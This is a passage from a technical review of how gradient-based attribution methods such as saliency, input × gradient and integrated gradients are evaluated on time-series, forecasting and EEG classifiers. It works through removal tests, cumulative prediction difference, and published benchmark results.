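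The probability can fall only slightly even when the map is right, because the recording may be so far from the boundary between the classes that losing important readings hardly matters. For example, if the score of the predicted class in a two-class network exceeds that of the other class by a margin of 10, and replacing the top readings lowers the margin to 5, the probability falls by less than 1%. For a recording with a margin of 2, the same loss of 5 reverses the prediction and lowers the probability by 95%. Measuring the change in the margin instead would show that the readings had the same effect in both recordings.

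Wei and colleagues recognise this problem. They calibrated a Transformer on the synthetic data so that its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely. This made the falls more consistent but did not change the ranking of the methods. The ranking therefore seems less sensitive to confident predictions than the result for a single recording is.

### A replacement value that belongs to one class

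The test result also depends on the recording's class, because a replacement value can itself be evidence for one of the classes. The dropout detector from the section on units and offsets is an extreme case. It predicts "dropout" when a reading $a$ falls from 1 to 0. Suppose a recording has ten readings and only $a$ matters. In a normal recording, replacing $a$ with zero switches the prediction from "normal" to "dropout". In a recording with a dropout, $a$ is already zero, so replacing it changes nothing. A perfect map therefore passes the test on normal recordings and fails it on recordings with a dropout. If the replacement value is 1, the map fails on normal recordings and passes on recordings with a dropout.

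Baer and colleagues measured such effects with the degradation score, which compares two orders of removal:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{lowest first}} - p_i^{\text{highest first}}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after $i$ replacements. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means the order makes no difference, and a negative score means the low-ranked readings mattered more. Damage that occurs in either order cancels, which removes some of the effect of distribution shift but not a bias toward one class. Suppose the evaluator stops after replacing five of the ten readings with zero. The perfect map of the dropout detector then scores 1 for normal recordings and 0 for dropouts, so it averages 0.9 on a test set with 90% normal recordings. With a replacement value of 1, the same map averages 0.1.

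Baer and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for differences in score between classes. With two classes, the penalty is half the gap between their average scores. If a method scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other in a balanced test set, its average is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5, so its adjusted score is 0. The adjusted score shows the imbalance but not its cause, so in this example even a perfect map would get 0.

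Baer and colleagues tested plain gradients, IG, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and an occlusion method on four public datasets, with two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet and InceptionTime. They altered readings in six ways, such as sign reversal and local averages, and also tried constants from −2 to 2. IG, Gradient SHAP and occlusion generally had the highest average scores, while plain gradients often scored near zero or below. The replacements with the best averages, often zeros or local averages, also tended to produce the largest differences between classes. Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to associate certain values with certain classes. A high average can therefore come from a replacement value that happens to push predictions from one class towards another.

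In their second study of 2025, Baer and colleagues planted signals in random noise and gave results by class. Each recording has 150 steps and contains one signal at a random position. In half of the datasets, the signal is twice as strong in one class as in the other. For InceptionTime, two of these datasets gave the following degradation scores:

| Signal and replacement | Gradients, weak signal | IG, weak signal | Gradients, strong signal | IG, strong signal |
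|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave, zeros | 0.371 | 0.537 | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Sine wave, noise | 0.230 | 0.383 | 0.458 | 0.412 |
| Trend, zeros | 0.207 | −0.011 | 0.426 | 0.718 |
| Trend, noise | 0.256 | 0.181 | 0.112 | 0.331 |

IG has the higher average in every row, but plain gradients score higher for one of the two classes: the strong signal on the sine waves and the weak signal on the trends. Poor accuracy cannot explain this, because the network classified 100% of the sine waves and 94% of the trends correctly. Which method has the higher average can therefore depend on the mix of classes in the test set. If 60% of the trend recordings contained the weak signal instead of half, gradients would average 0.295 and IG 0.281 with zero replacement.

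The network also affects which class IG scores better on. With trends and zero replacement, IG scored far better for the strong signal than for the weak one on InceptionTime, but on ResNet it scored 0.446 for the weak signal and only 0.051 for the strong one. The recordings and the replacement value were the same, so this difference must come at least partly from what each network learned.

Baer and colleagues also scored how well each map located the signals. For InceptionTime on the sine waves and trends, IG located them better than gradients for both classes, including the strong sine wave, where gradients did better in the removal test. Over all 16 combinations of network and dataset, however, gradients located the signal better for both classes in nine and IG in only four. IG therefore did not beat saliency consistently on these signals, as it had in the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues.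 Within each class, the rank correlation between location and removal scores ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29, so neither score can safely replace the other.

### Neutral and regenerated replacements

Another approach is to replace a removed stretch with a plausible alternative. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a recording into regions, such as the P wave, main spike and T wave of a heartbeat, and uses a statistical model to draw a new curve for each region it removes. The statistical model takes the region's level, slope, variability and peak from reference recordings and fits the curve to the samples on either side. The paper tests input × gradient and IG, but not saliency, with both this replacement and a neutral one that isn't designed to look real. It measures the rank correlation between a region's score and the classifier's response when that region is removed,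 where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. All the classifiers were InceptionTime networks.

| Dataset | IG, neutral | Input × gradient, neutral | IG, regenerated | Input × gradient, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | 0.568 | 0.530 | −0.288 | −0.293 |
| Mixed | 0.358 | 0.309 | 0.526 | 0.598 |
| ECG | 0.426 | 0.266 | 0.518 | 0.427 |
| LUDB | 0.406 | 0.148 | 0.317 | 0.134 |
| FordA | 0.311 | 0.265 | 0.077 | 0.047 |
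| Wafer | 0.081 | −0.266 | 0.007 | 0.113 |

Synth and Mixed contain planted signals, and Mixed also includes inputs that do not change over time. ECG and LUDB are heart recordings, and FordA and Wafer come from industrial sensors. With the neutral replacement, IG leads on all six datasets. With regenerated regions, input × gradient leads on Mixed and Wafer, and the order is unchanged on the other four.

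IG's lead is most convincing on the two sets of heart recordings, where it holds with both replacements and is at least 0.09. Several other gaps are too small to interpret, because the table covers 100 recordings for ECG but only 20 to 30 for every other dataset. In another comparison with samples of that size, Menadjiev and colleagues report standard errors of 0.05 to 0.08 for a fast version of their own method. If the errors here are similar, the gaps of 0.005 on Synth and 0.03 on FordA can't be distinguished from noise, and even the reversal on Wafer is uncertain.

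The choice of replacement often affects the faithfulness score more than the choice of method. On Synth, both methods' scores drop from above 0.5 to almost −0.3 when regenerated regions are used instead of neutral ones. On FordA, both fall from around 0.3 to nearly zero. Depending on the replacement, a researcher could truthfully report from the same maps that gradient methods are fairly faithful or that they are useless.

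Regenerated regions are not necessarily a better standard than neutral ones. The replacement curves come from a smooth statistical model, but the background in Synth is independent noise, which is not smooth. Menadjiev and colleagues found that their model fitted Synth worse than real heartbeats, so the replacements may also be unlike the data the network was trained on. They also found that the model's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate on both Synth and ECG. When they tried more flexible models on Synth, their method's score fell with regenerated regions and rose with neutral ones, so what counts as realistic depends on the choice of generator.

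Menadjiev and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because GRAIL is their own method. GRAIL scores regions by regenerating them, and it gets the highest scores in the test that regenerates them, between 0.54 and 0.92 with given regions. They warn that a test favours methods that remove information the same way it does, so they report both replacements. That warning applies to GRAIL as well. With the neutral replacement, IG scores higher than GRAIL on five of the six datasets, including ECG (0.426 against 0.374). The comparison between IG and input × gradient is less exposed to this bias, because neither method uses the generator.

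### Replacing past values in a forecast

For forecasts, an evaluator replaces past values, or lags, and checks whether the prediction moves. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, did this with MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model. It received 512 past steps and predicted the next 72, and the attribution methods ranked the most recent 128 lags. Li and colleagues replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset's average. A forecast step counts as a pass if two conditions hold:

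$$\frac{|\hat{y}_h^{\text{top}} - \hat{y}_h|}{|\hat{y}_h| + \epsilon} \ge \alpha, \qquad |\hat{y}_h^{\text{top}} - \hat{y}_h| \ge \gamma\,\Delta_h^{\text{control}}$$

where $\hat{y}_h$ is the forecast for step $h$, $\hat{y}_h^{\text{top}}$ the forecast after the replacement, and $\Delta_h^{\text{control}}$ the change after replacing random and bottom-ranked lags instead. The change must therefore be large relative to the forecast and clearly larger than the control change. The first condition is easy to meet if the forecast is close to zero. Li and colleagues do not give the thresholds $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ or the number of lags replaced, so the pass rates are useful only for comparisons within their study:

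| Dataset | Random scores | IG | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (industrial monitoring) | 13.9% | 83.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Exchange (finance) | 17.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% | 88.9% |
| ILI (epidemiology) | 17.0% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 67.1% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 48.5% | 64.8% | 96.3% |

IG passed 48.5% to 83.8% of the tests, compared with 7.4% to 17.3% for random scores, so its top-ranked lags clearly mattered more to the forecasts than randomly chosen ones. IG took 52 to 259 seconds, while semantic flow, the method Li and colleagues propose, took 2 to 15. They did not test saliency or input × gradient.

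Semantic flow beat IG on three datasets, but its formula casts doubt on what the test rewards. The score of lag $j$ for forecast step $h$ is

$$S(j, h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, w_h(a)$$

where $m$ is the distance that the model's internal representation moves from one step to the next, and $w_h$ is a positive weight. No term can be negative, so the score never falls as $j$ increases. Apart from ties, the lags then have the same order for every series and every forecast step, and the top-ranked ones always form a single block at one end of the window. Taken literally, the formula puts that block at the oldest end, but the map that Li and colleagues show for Weather has its highest scores at the most recent lags.

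If their software follows the map, semantic flow always picks the latest readings, and it passes 67% to 99% of the tests without adapting to the series. Using the dataset average as the replacement value could explain much of that success. When an exchange rate has moved far from its long-term average, replacing the latest readings creates a sudden jump just before the forecast begins, and almost any forecaster would react. Replacing scattered random lags leaves their neighbours in place and causes no such jump. Li and colleagues compared IG only with random and bottom-ranked lags. A control that always replaces the most recent lags would show how much of IG's pass rate comes from recency.

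## Points that count for and against the prediction (TIMING, 2025)

Some readings in a recording raise the probability of the predicted class and others lower it. Many removal tests replace all the top-ranked readings at once and compare the output before and after, so opposite effects cancel. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that this cancellation has made IG look worse on time series than it is.

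### How opposite effects cancel

Suppose four readings shift a class probability from 0.5 by +0.30, −0.30, +0.05 and +0.05, so the classifier returns 0.60. Suppose also that replacing a reading removes exactly its contribution. Method A correctly ranks the two large contributions first, while method B ranks the two small ones first.

| | Start | One reading replaced | Two readings replaced | Net change | Sum of the steps |
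|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

By net change, B wins although it missed both of the readings that matter most. Adding up the steps puts A first, which is the idea behind cumulative prediction difference (CPD). The evaluator sorts the readings by the absolute value of their scores, replaces them one at a time from the top, and adds up how far the class probabilities move at each step:

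$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{c} \left| p_{c,k} - p_{c,k-1} \right|$$

Here $p_{c,k}$ is the probability of class $c$ after $k$ replacements, and $K$ is the number of readings replaced. With two classes, every change counts twice because the other class's probability changes by the same amount, so the CPD is 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B.

Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same sum but starts with the readings that have the lowest absolute scores. Replacing unimportant readings should barely change the output, so a lower CPP is better. In the example, CPP is 0.2 for A and 1.2 for B.

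### IG under the older and newer metrics

The main experiment uses MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. Each of the 22,988 admissions has 32 clinical measurements over 48 hours, and a small recurrent network predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Jang and colleagues compared IG with 12 existing methods and their own, TIMING, using zeros as the replacement. Two of the existing methods, Extrmask and ContraLSP, learn a mask over the recording.

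| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 20% (lower is better) | Fall in class probability after removing 20% (higher is better) | CPD, 50 readings | CPD, 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 97.4% | 0.001 | 0.342 | 0.469 |
| Gradient SHAP | 97.5% | 0.006 | 0.327 | 0.447 |
| DeepLIFT | 97.4% | 0.000 | 0.142 | 0.189 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.234 | 0.204 | 0.281 |
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.127 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
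| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.004 | 0.366 | 0.505 |

The two mask methods are far ahead on the older metrics, where IG seems almost useless, but on CPD IG comes second only to TIMING. In a separate test with 10% of the readings removed, removing IG's top readings by absolute score left 97.4% of the predictions unchanged. Removing them by signed score, which starts with the readings that most support the prediction, left only 85.5% unchanged, compared with 93.0% for Extrmask. IG can therefore rank behind or ahead of Extrmask, depending on how its scores are sorted.

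The conflict is even larger for a convolutional network trained on the same task. Removing 20% of the readings left 58.3% of the predictions unchanged for ContraLSP and 90.5% for IG, but the CPD for 50 readings was 0.132 for ContraLSP and 0.925 for IG. IG also had a higher CPD than Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on five other real datasets (body movement, boiler faults, epilepsy, wafer production and freezers). Its lead over Gradient SHAP, a closely related method, was small on every dataset, and Gradient SHAP scored slightly higher on MIMIC-III when average values replaced the removed readings.

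On Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset in which a hidden state decides which of three channels determines the label, IG had a higher CPD than ContraLSP (0.196 compared with 0.158). ContraLSP located the planted cells much better, with an area under the recall curve of 0.851 compared with 0.433 for IG. Jang and colleagues give more weight to CPD because a network does not necessarily use the planted cells.

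TIMING did not test saliency or input × gradient. In a linear model with zero replacement, input × gradient and zero-baseline IG both give each reading's exact contribution, so both achieve the highest possible CPD. Saliency generally does not achieve it because it ignores the size of the reading. A CPD comparison of all three would therefore favor methods that multiply by the input, as Mercier and colleagues' insertion test did. But it would avoid Captum's mixed sign defaults, since CPD takes absolute values for every method.

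### What CPD rewards

CPD is at least as large as the net change in the output, and reversals in the output's direction increase it further. Suppose five readings contribute +4, +4, +4, −4 and −4 to the margin between two classes, and a sigmoid turns the total of 4 into a probability of 0.982. All five have the same absolute score, so every order is equally correct. Replacing them in alternating order moves the probability between 0.982 and 0.5 at every step, for a CPD of 4.82 summed over both classes. If the three positive readings go first, the probability soon approaches zero, where further changes have little effect, and the CPD is only 2.96. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate CPD and advise against using signs to choose the order.

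CPD also doesn't measure whether the signs are right, because reversing every sign in a map leaves the absolute values, and therefore the CPD, unchanged. A high CPD shows that IG found influential readings, but not that it correctly separated the readings that support the prediction from those that count against it. Jang and colleagues claim this separation as the advantage of signed scores. Testing it requires removing each group separately.

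*TimeSliver* (2026) reports such a test for points that count against a class. Removing these points should raise the class's score. On EEG recordings, removing 2% of the points chosen by IG raised it by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.12 for TimeX++, while removing random points lowered it by 0.11. With IG, the score rose by only 0.02 on the FordA engine recordings and fell by 0.12 on audio. The spread between results was as large as these differences. The paper interprets average rises near zero as a sign that most samples have no points against the class. Where that is true, cancellation cannot explain a poor result for IG.

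The CPD values for 50 and 100 replaced readings describe the top of the ranking, not the whole map, since 50 readings are only about 3% of a MIMIC-III recording. ContraLSP has a CPD of 0.028 after 100 replacements, but removing 20% of the readings lowered the class probability by 0.127. With two classes, its CPD at 20% must be at least 0.25 if both tests order and replace readings in the same way. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, so it isn't clear how much CPD a method could achieve by chance.

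### The objection to IG's straight path

Although IG did well, Jang and colleagues object to how it computes its scores. With a zero baseline, every point on the path is a copy of the whole recording at reduced height. The path for a heartbeat contains the same heartbeat at 10%, 50% and 90% of its height, so the proportions between time steps never change. IG therefore never tests how the network responds when one part of a pattern is missing. The shrunken copies may also be unlike anything in the training data, which could make their gradients unreliable. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (2026) also raises the second objection, and instead looks for a path that stays in regions covered by the training data.

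How serious this problem is depends on the network. In ReLU networks without biases and in forecasters with RevIN, the gradient is the same all along the path, so unrealistic copies cannot distort it. For other networks, a copy scaled to 90% of the input may be ordinary, while one scaled to 1% is nearly a flat line. Jang and colleagues don't measure how unusual the signals on the path are. They support the objection indirectly, by changing the path and checking whether CPD improves.

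### Holding segments in place

TIMING keeps parts of the recording at their real values while the rest grows from zero:

1. Choose random segments, each within one channel, and hold them at their real values.
2. Scale all other readings by $\alpha$, as IG does, and compute the gradient.
3. Repeat with a new set of segments at each value of $\alpha$.
4. For each reading, average the gradients from the steps in which it was not held, and multiply by its value.

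By default, TIMING holds fixed 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps each, which may overlap. It draws new segments at each integration step instead of computing a full IG map for every set of segments, so it needs about as many gradients as IG. On MIMIC-III it took 0.04 seconds per recording.

The event detector's strong event, with samples of 3 and 1, shows the effect. Suppose each sample is held half the time, independently of the other. When $b$ stays at 1, the detector is already saturated, so $a$ scores 0. When $b$ grows along with $a$, $a$ scores 0.75, as in IG. The average is 0.375 for $a$ and, by the same reasoning, 0.125 for $b$. These add up to 0.5, but the output rises by 1 from the baseline, so the new scores don't satisfy completeness. They do predict the effects of the three possible removals better than IG, with a mean squared error of 0.14 compared with 0.21.

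If each reading moves with probability $p$ independently of the others, a short calculation gives the total:

$$\sum_{i,t} \phi_{i,t} = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}_M\big[f((1-M) \odot x)\big]}{p}$$

where $M$ is 1 for readings that move and 0 for readings that stay, and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. A user could check a map against this total instead of the usual one. With segments there is no single $p$, because readings near the ends of a recording are held less often. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives a similar result for averaging IG over baselines on the straight line. The scores then miss the usual total by the average output at those baselines minus the output at the original one.

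Jang and colleagues state that TIMING does not satisfy completeness. They prove that it keeps implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function get the same map. It also keeps IG's sensitivity axiom. They don't test stability under noise. As with SmoothGrad, a fair test would use the same random choices before and after the perturbation.

### How much the segments gain

On MIMIC-III with 50 readings replaced by zeros, CPD was 0.342 for IG, 0.350 to 0.354 when random single cells were held fixed, and 0.366 when segments were held fixed. Each value has a standard error of about 0.02. All twelve settings tested for the number and length of segments scored higher than IG, from 0.345 to 0.366. The headline gain comes from the default setting, which scored highest.

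With 10% of the readings replaced by zeros, the gain over IG was 1% on the freezer data, 5% on body movement, 9% on MIMIC-III, 11% on epilepsy, 35% on wafers and 110% on boiler faults. The wafer and boiler gains are far larger than their standard errors.

The test may favour TIMING, however. It replaces some readings with zeros and leaves the rest unchanged, and TIMING computes gradients on similar mixtures, while IG does not. If this similarity helps TIMING, its gain should shrink when the test uses another replacement value. Using averages instead of zeros does reduce the gain, from 9% to 3% on MIMIC-III, from 5% to 3% on body movement and from 110% to 66% on boiler faults. The gain remains positive, so the similarity does not explain all of it.

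### Later results

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, a team that includes all three researchers behind TIMING, applied CPD and CPP to changes between consecutive predictions. They explained an LSTM that predicts when an intensive-care patient's condition will deteriorate, and replaced each removed reading with the last earlier value. The results, multiplied by 1,000, include:

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) |
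|---|---|---|
| IG | 13.4 | 33.6 |
| TIMING | 15.0 | 31.2 |
| Extrmask | 16.7 | 29.9 |
| TimeX | 17.0 | 50.3 |
| WinIT | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| SWING | 23.9 | 17.8 |

TIMING again beats IG, but IG is only eighth of 15 methods by CPD. WinIT, which scores a reading by its effect on predictions over a window of time, is well ahead of IG here, although in the TIMING study its CPD was 0.020, compared with 0.342 for IG. The task, the network and the values used to replace removed readings all changed, so the cause is unclear. The replacement values probably contributed, since in a separate comparison zeros gave more than twice the CPD of earlier values for the same method and produced much less realistic recordings. Kim and colleagues still call IG a strong baseline, but their results don't support a general claim that it outperforms recent methods.

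They also criticise CPD for ignoring the order within the replaced set when effects simply add up. For example, replacing contributions of 0.30 and 0.05 gives the same total in either order. They therefore average CPD over all smaller numbers of replacements. CPD also ignores the size of the scores, so they measure the correlation between scores and output changes, which was 0.17 for IG, 0.19 for TIMING and 0.40 for SWING.

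SWING, their own method, replaces IG's zero baseline with the window one step earlier and moves through real past windows, interpolating between neighbours. Its scores add up to the change in prediction, so a more realistic path can preserve completeness. But its baseline for each reading is the previous reading, which is close to the value that the test inserts. SWING therefore does best in a test that resembles it, as TIMING does when the test inserts zeros.

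Whether an evaluator should ignore signs depends on the purpose. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) scores the cells of a forecaster's input by their effect on its error. Cells with positive scores reduce the error, and cells with negative scores increase it. The signs help decide which cells to delete first, because deleting a harmful cell improves the forecast. CPD would count that improvement the same as an equally large deterioration.

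### Dependence between time steps

Even a perfect score for each reading leaves out how the readings affect one another. If an early reading influences a later one, which then determines the forecast, should the early reading get a score? *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, argues that scores for single time steps cannot answer such questions reliably. It uses three models with two readings:

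$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= \beta x_2 \\ f_2 &= \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1 \\ f_3 &= \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1) \end{aligned}$$

For the first two models, the later reading is $x_2 = \delta x_1$ plus noise. The first model, $f_1$, uses only $x_2$, while the second, $f_2$, also uses $x_1$ directly. A marginal score measures how much the expected forecast changes when $x_1$ alone is known. It is nonzero even for $f_1$, because $x_1$ helps predict $x_2$. The score is proportional to $|\beta\delta|$ for $f_1$ and $|\beta\delta + \gamma|$ for $f_2$. If $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, these are equal, so the score does not distinguish the models.

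This argument does not apply to saliency, input × gradient or IG. A partial derivative holds $x_2$ fixed, so it is exactly zero for $x_1$ in $f_1$ and nonzero in $f_2$. The preprint's experiments confirm this for saliency and IG, although its later discussion wrongly extends the argument to saliency. The average absolute scores for $x_1$ were:

| Model | Saliency | IG | Score the preprint requires |
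|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | above 0 |
| $f_3$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

Input × gradient was not in the experiment, but it equals zero-baseline IG for linear models.

The third model has a different problem, which does affect all three methods. Because $x_2$ equals $\delta x_1$ exactly, the term in brackets is zero for every real recording, so $f_3$ gives the same forecast as $f_1$. Yet the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $-\gamma\delta$, because changing $x_1$ alone breaks the relationship. The preprint counts this as an error because it requires models that agree on all real data to have the same scores. But as with the two event detectors that agree on all real recordings, the difference matters to an engineer who expects corrupted readings.

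A more realistic path would not remove the disagreement. With a zero baseline, every point on IG's path for $f_3$ already satisfies $x_2 = \delta x_1$, the relationship in the data. IG still gives $x_1$ a score because each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one reading alone.

Neighbouring samples in real data rarely determine each other exactly. If $x_2$ contains any noise, $f_3$ and $f_1$ differ by $\gamma$ times that noise, so $x_1$ is a direct influence under the preprint's definition. But if the noise is small, that influence barely affects real forecasts, while the gradient stays at $-\gamma\delta$. A high score on one of several nearly identical samples is therefore weak evidence that the sample matters in practice.

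The alternatives tested in the preprint, WinIT and the related method FIT, have the opposite weakness. They replace readings with plausible values and correctly give $x_1$ zero in $f_3$, but they also give it zero in $f_2$, where it has a real effect. The preprint proposes a table of influences between variables at each time lag, but does not settle how to fill it reliably. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) builds the dependencies into IG's path, so that the chain rule separates an input's direct effect from its effect through later inputs. In $f_1$, the early reading would then have no direct effect but an indirect effect of $\beta\delta$ per unit. The user has to supply or estimate the dependencies, which cannot be obtained from the forecaster's gradient alone.

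## Brain recordings and simulated brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe why these recordings are difficult: the signal is weak compared with the noise, each recording contains many values, and recordings vary much more between people than within one person. Current from a single source in the brain also spreads through the head, so every electrode picks up some of it and neighbouring channels record largely the same signal. Much of the useful information is in rhythms, such as alpha waves at 8–13 Hz, rather than in any single value. A network can therefore use hundreds of correlated readings, and the raw trace does not show which ones it used.

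### Simulated EEG with known sources

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, placed artificial sources in a computer model of the head, calculated the resulting voltages at 62 electrodes and added noise. Each recording lasts one second and has 250 samples per channel. They set three tasks:

- **Time:** four classes of brief voltage peak, which differ in timing, sign or source
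- **Frequency:** four classes of burst, in bands between 3 and 58 Hz
- **Place:** sources in the left or the right half of the brain

For each task they trained a convolutional network at five noise levels. At the noisiest level, −23 decibels, the signal has about 0.5% of the noise's power. Accuracy on the frequency task fell from 98% at the least noisy level to 42% at the noisiest. Guessing would give 25%.

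The researchers compared 12 methods, including saliency and input × gradient but not IG. For the time and frequency tasks, they measured the share of a map's total score that fell within the planted signal. DeepLIFT scored highest on both, closely followed by input × gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Saliency also located the signals well, but when the researchers randomized the training labels or the network's weights, its maps stayed similar to the originals in all three tasks. Input × gradient, DeepLIFT and LRP passed both randomization tests. Saliency's failure matters for EEG research because saliency was the most common method in the 33 studies the researchers reviewed in 2021.

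The location scores are more informative for the time task than for the frequency task. In the frequency task, a burst fills roughly half of the recording, so a map with equal values everywhere would score about 0.5, and the researchers count anything above 0.55 as good. In the time task, a voltage peak lasts only 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the same flat map would score 0.05 to 0.1. The frequency task also tests only whether a map marks the time of the burst, so a map could pass without showing that the network responds to 10 Hz and not to 20 Hz.

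### Signs and the failed randomization tests

The plain gradient passed these tests on images, and Mercier and colleagues found that shuffling the labels changed saliency maps more than input × gradient maps. The EEG result is the opposite, possibly in part because of how signs were treated. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal define saliency as the signed gradient, but they used Captum, so their saliency maps may have been unsigned.

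Taking absolute values could make gradient maps from unrelated networks look similar. Suppose two such networks both ignore the same half of a recording, perhaps because they share an architecture, and have independent Gaussian gradients in the other half. Their signed gradient maps have a correlation of zero, but their absolute maps have a correlation of 0.47 because both are zero in the same places. The study's other similarity measure, the structural similarity index, also compares average brightness, which helps raise the score for two maps without negative values.

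Signs are unlikely to explain everything, since Mercier and colleagues probably used absolute saliency too and still found low correlations, though their network, signals and similarity measure were different. Repeating the EEG test with signed saliency would show how much of the failure comes from the gradient itself.

### Real EEG and two classifiers

In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested all three methods and four others on real brain recordings. The three datasets come from people imagining movements, people seeing a computer misread their choice of letter, and drowsy and alert drivers. They trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and InterpretableCNN, and evaluated the maps on 900 to 1,100 recordings per dataset. For IG they used a zero baseline and 100 steps.

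For their sensitivity test, they adapted Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-n. They set a random stretch of one channel to zero, added up the scores of the removed readings, and recorded the change in the output. After 100 such removals, they calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the output changes. They also ran an ordinary removal test, again with zeros, and compared every method with random maps.

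Input × gradient, IG, DeepLIFT and LRP performed similarly and did better than the random maps. Their median correlations ranged from 0.4 to 1, depending on the network, dataset and length of the stretch. Removing less than 10% of the readings in order of their scores brought the probability of the predicted class below 0.2 in every condition. Saliency's median correlations were mostly around zero, and in most conditions it did no better than a random map.

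Cui and colleagues explain the gap with a linear model, where input × gradient gives the exact effect of setting a reading to zero. Saliency gives only the size of the weight, regardless of the reading. EEG readings are negative about as often as positive, so the sum of the weights in a stretch doesn't indicate whether removing it will raise or lower the output. Saliency would therefore have a correlation of about zero in this test even for a linear model, where the gradient is exactly right. The researchers conclude that saliency may be unsuitable for EEG classifiers, but their evidence supports this only for predicting the effect of removing readings.

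They did not run randomization tests. Across the two 2023 studies, input × gradient passed both randomization and removal-based tests on EEG, while IG passed only removal-based tests.

Even the better methods sometimes failed on individual recordings. In one example, InterpretableCNN's map scored electrode CP3 highest, but removing that channel raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.60 to 0.98. EEGNet's map of the same recording looked similar but did much better in the sensitivity test, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.89, compared with 0.09 to 0.59 for InterpretableCNN's. A user could not have seen this difference from the maps alone, so Cui and colleagues recommend printing the test results for each recording next to its map.

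### Blinks, muscles and textbook rhythms

Many EEG studies judge a map by whether it highlights features that specialists consider relevant. This measures agreement with experts, which can conflict with faithfulness to the model. *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates* warns that classifiers easily come to rely on head and eye movements. It cites a finding by Brunner and colleagues that a popular brain-computer interface, supposedly independent of where the user looks, depends substantially on eye movements.

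Cui and colleagues found similar cases. One network used eye blinks as evidence that the computer had read the user's letter correctly, possibly because people blink with relief. Many recordings of alert drivers contained electrical noise from tense scalp muscles, and the network used this noise as evidence of alertness. A faithful map has to highlight the blinks and the muscle noise, so a neurologist might reject it even though the fault is in the classifier. A method that always highlighted the textbook rhythm would look right to the neurologist regardless of what the network had learned.

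### Sleep stages and the scoring manual

*Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) compares five attribution methods on a network that assigns 30-second segments of one EEG channel to a sleep stage. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's scoring manual associates each stage with a frequency band, such as slow delta waves of 0.5–4 Hz for deep sleep. The researchers filtered each segment to the band for its stage, measured the strength of that rhythm over time, and calculated the rank correlation between that strength and the attribution scores. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the segment's 3,000 samples in the same order.

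For Sleep-EDF, a set of recordings from 20 healthy adults, the correlations were:

| Method | Wake | N1 (light) | N2 | N3 (deep) | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.121 |
| DeepLIFT variant | 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| SHAP variant | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.084 |
| IG | 0.092 | 0.118 | 0.204 | 0.290 | 0.199 |

On Sleep-EDF, IG is highest for every sleep stage. A second dataset, DREAMT, contains 100 patients in four groups based on how often their breathing is interrupted during sleep. IG has the highest average in every group, ranging from 0.112 to 0.141. The researchers rank the SHAP variant ahead of DeepLIFT in all settings, but in their Sleep-EDF results, DeepLIFT is ahead for four of the five stages.

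They did not test plain input × gradient. They describe their DeepLIFT variant as an approximation in that form:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{g_i(x) + g_i(x')}{2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to reading $i$. The formula multiplies the distance from the baseline by the average of the gradients at the two ends of the straight path, so it is IG with only two points. If the software computed this formula, the difference between DeepLIFT and IG in the table comes from the 50 steps that IG used along the path. The usual DeepLIFT rule, which Cui and colleagues give, instead replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output change to its input change.

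The study calls these correlations "attribution fidelity", but they measure agreement with the manual. It has no removal or randomization test. It cites Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal as evidence that IG locates EEG signals well in time, although they did not test IG. The mistake may come from a figure caption in their paper that spells out "IxG" as "integrated gradient".

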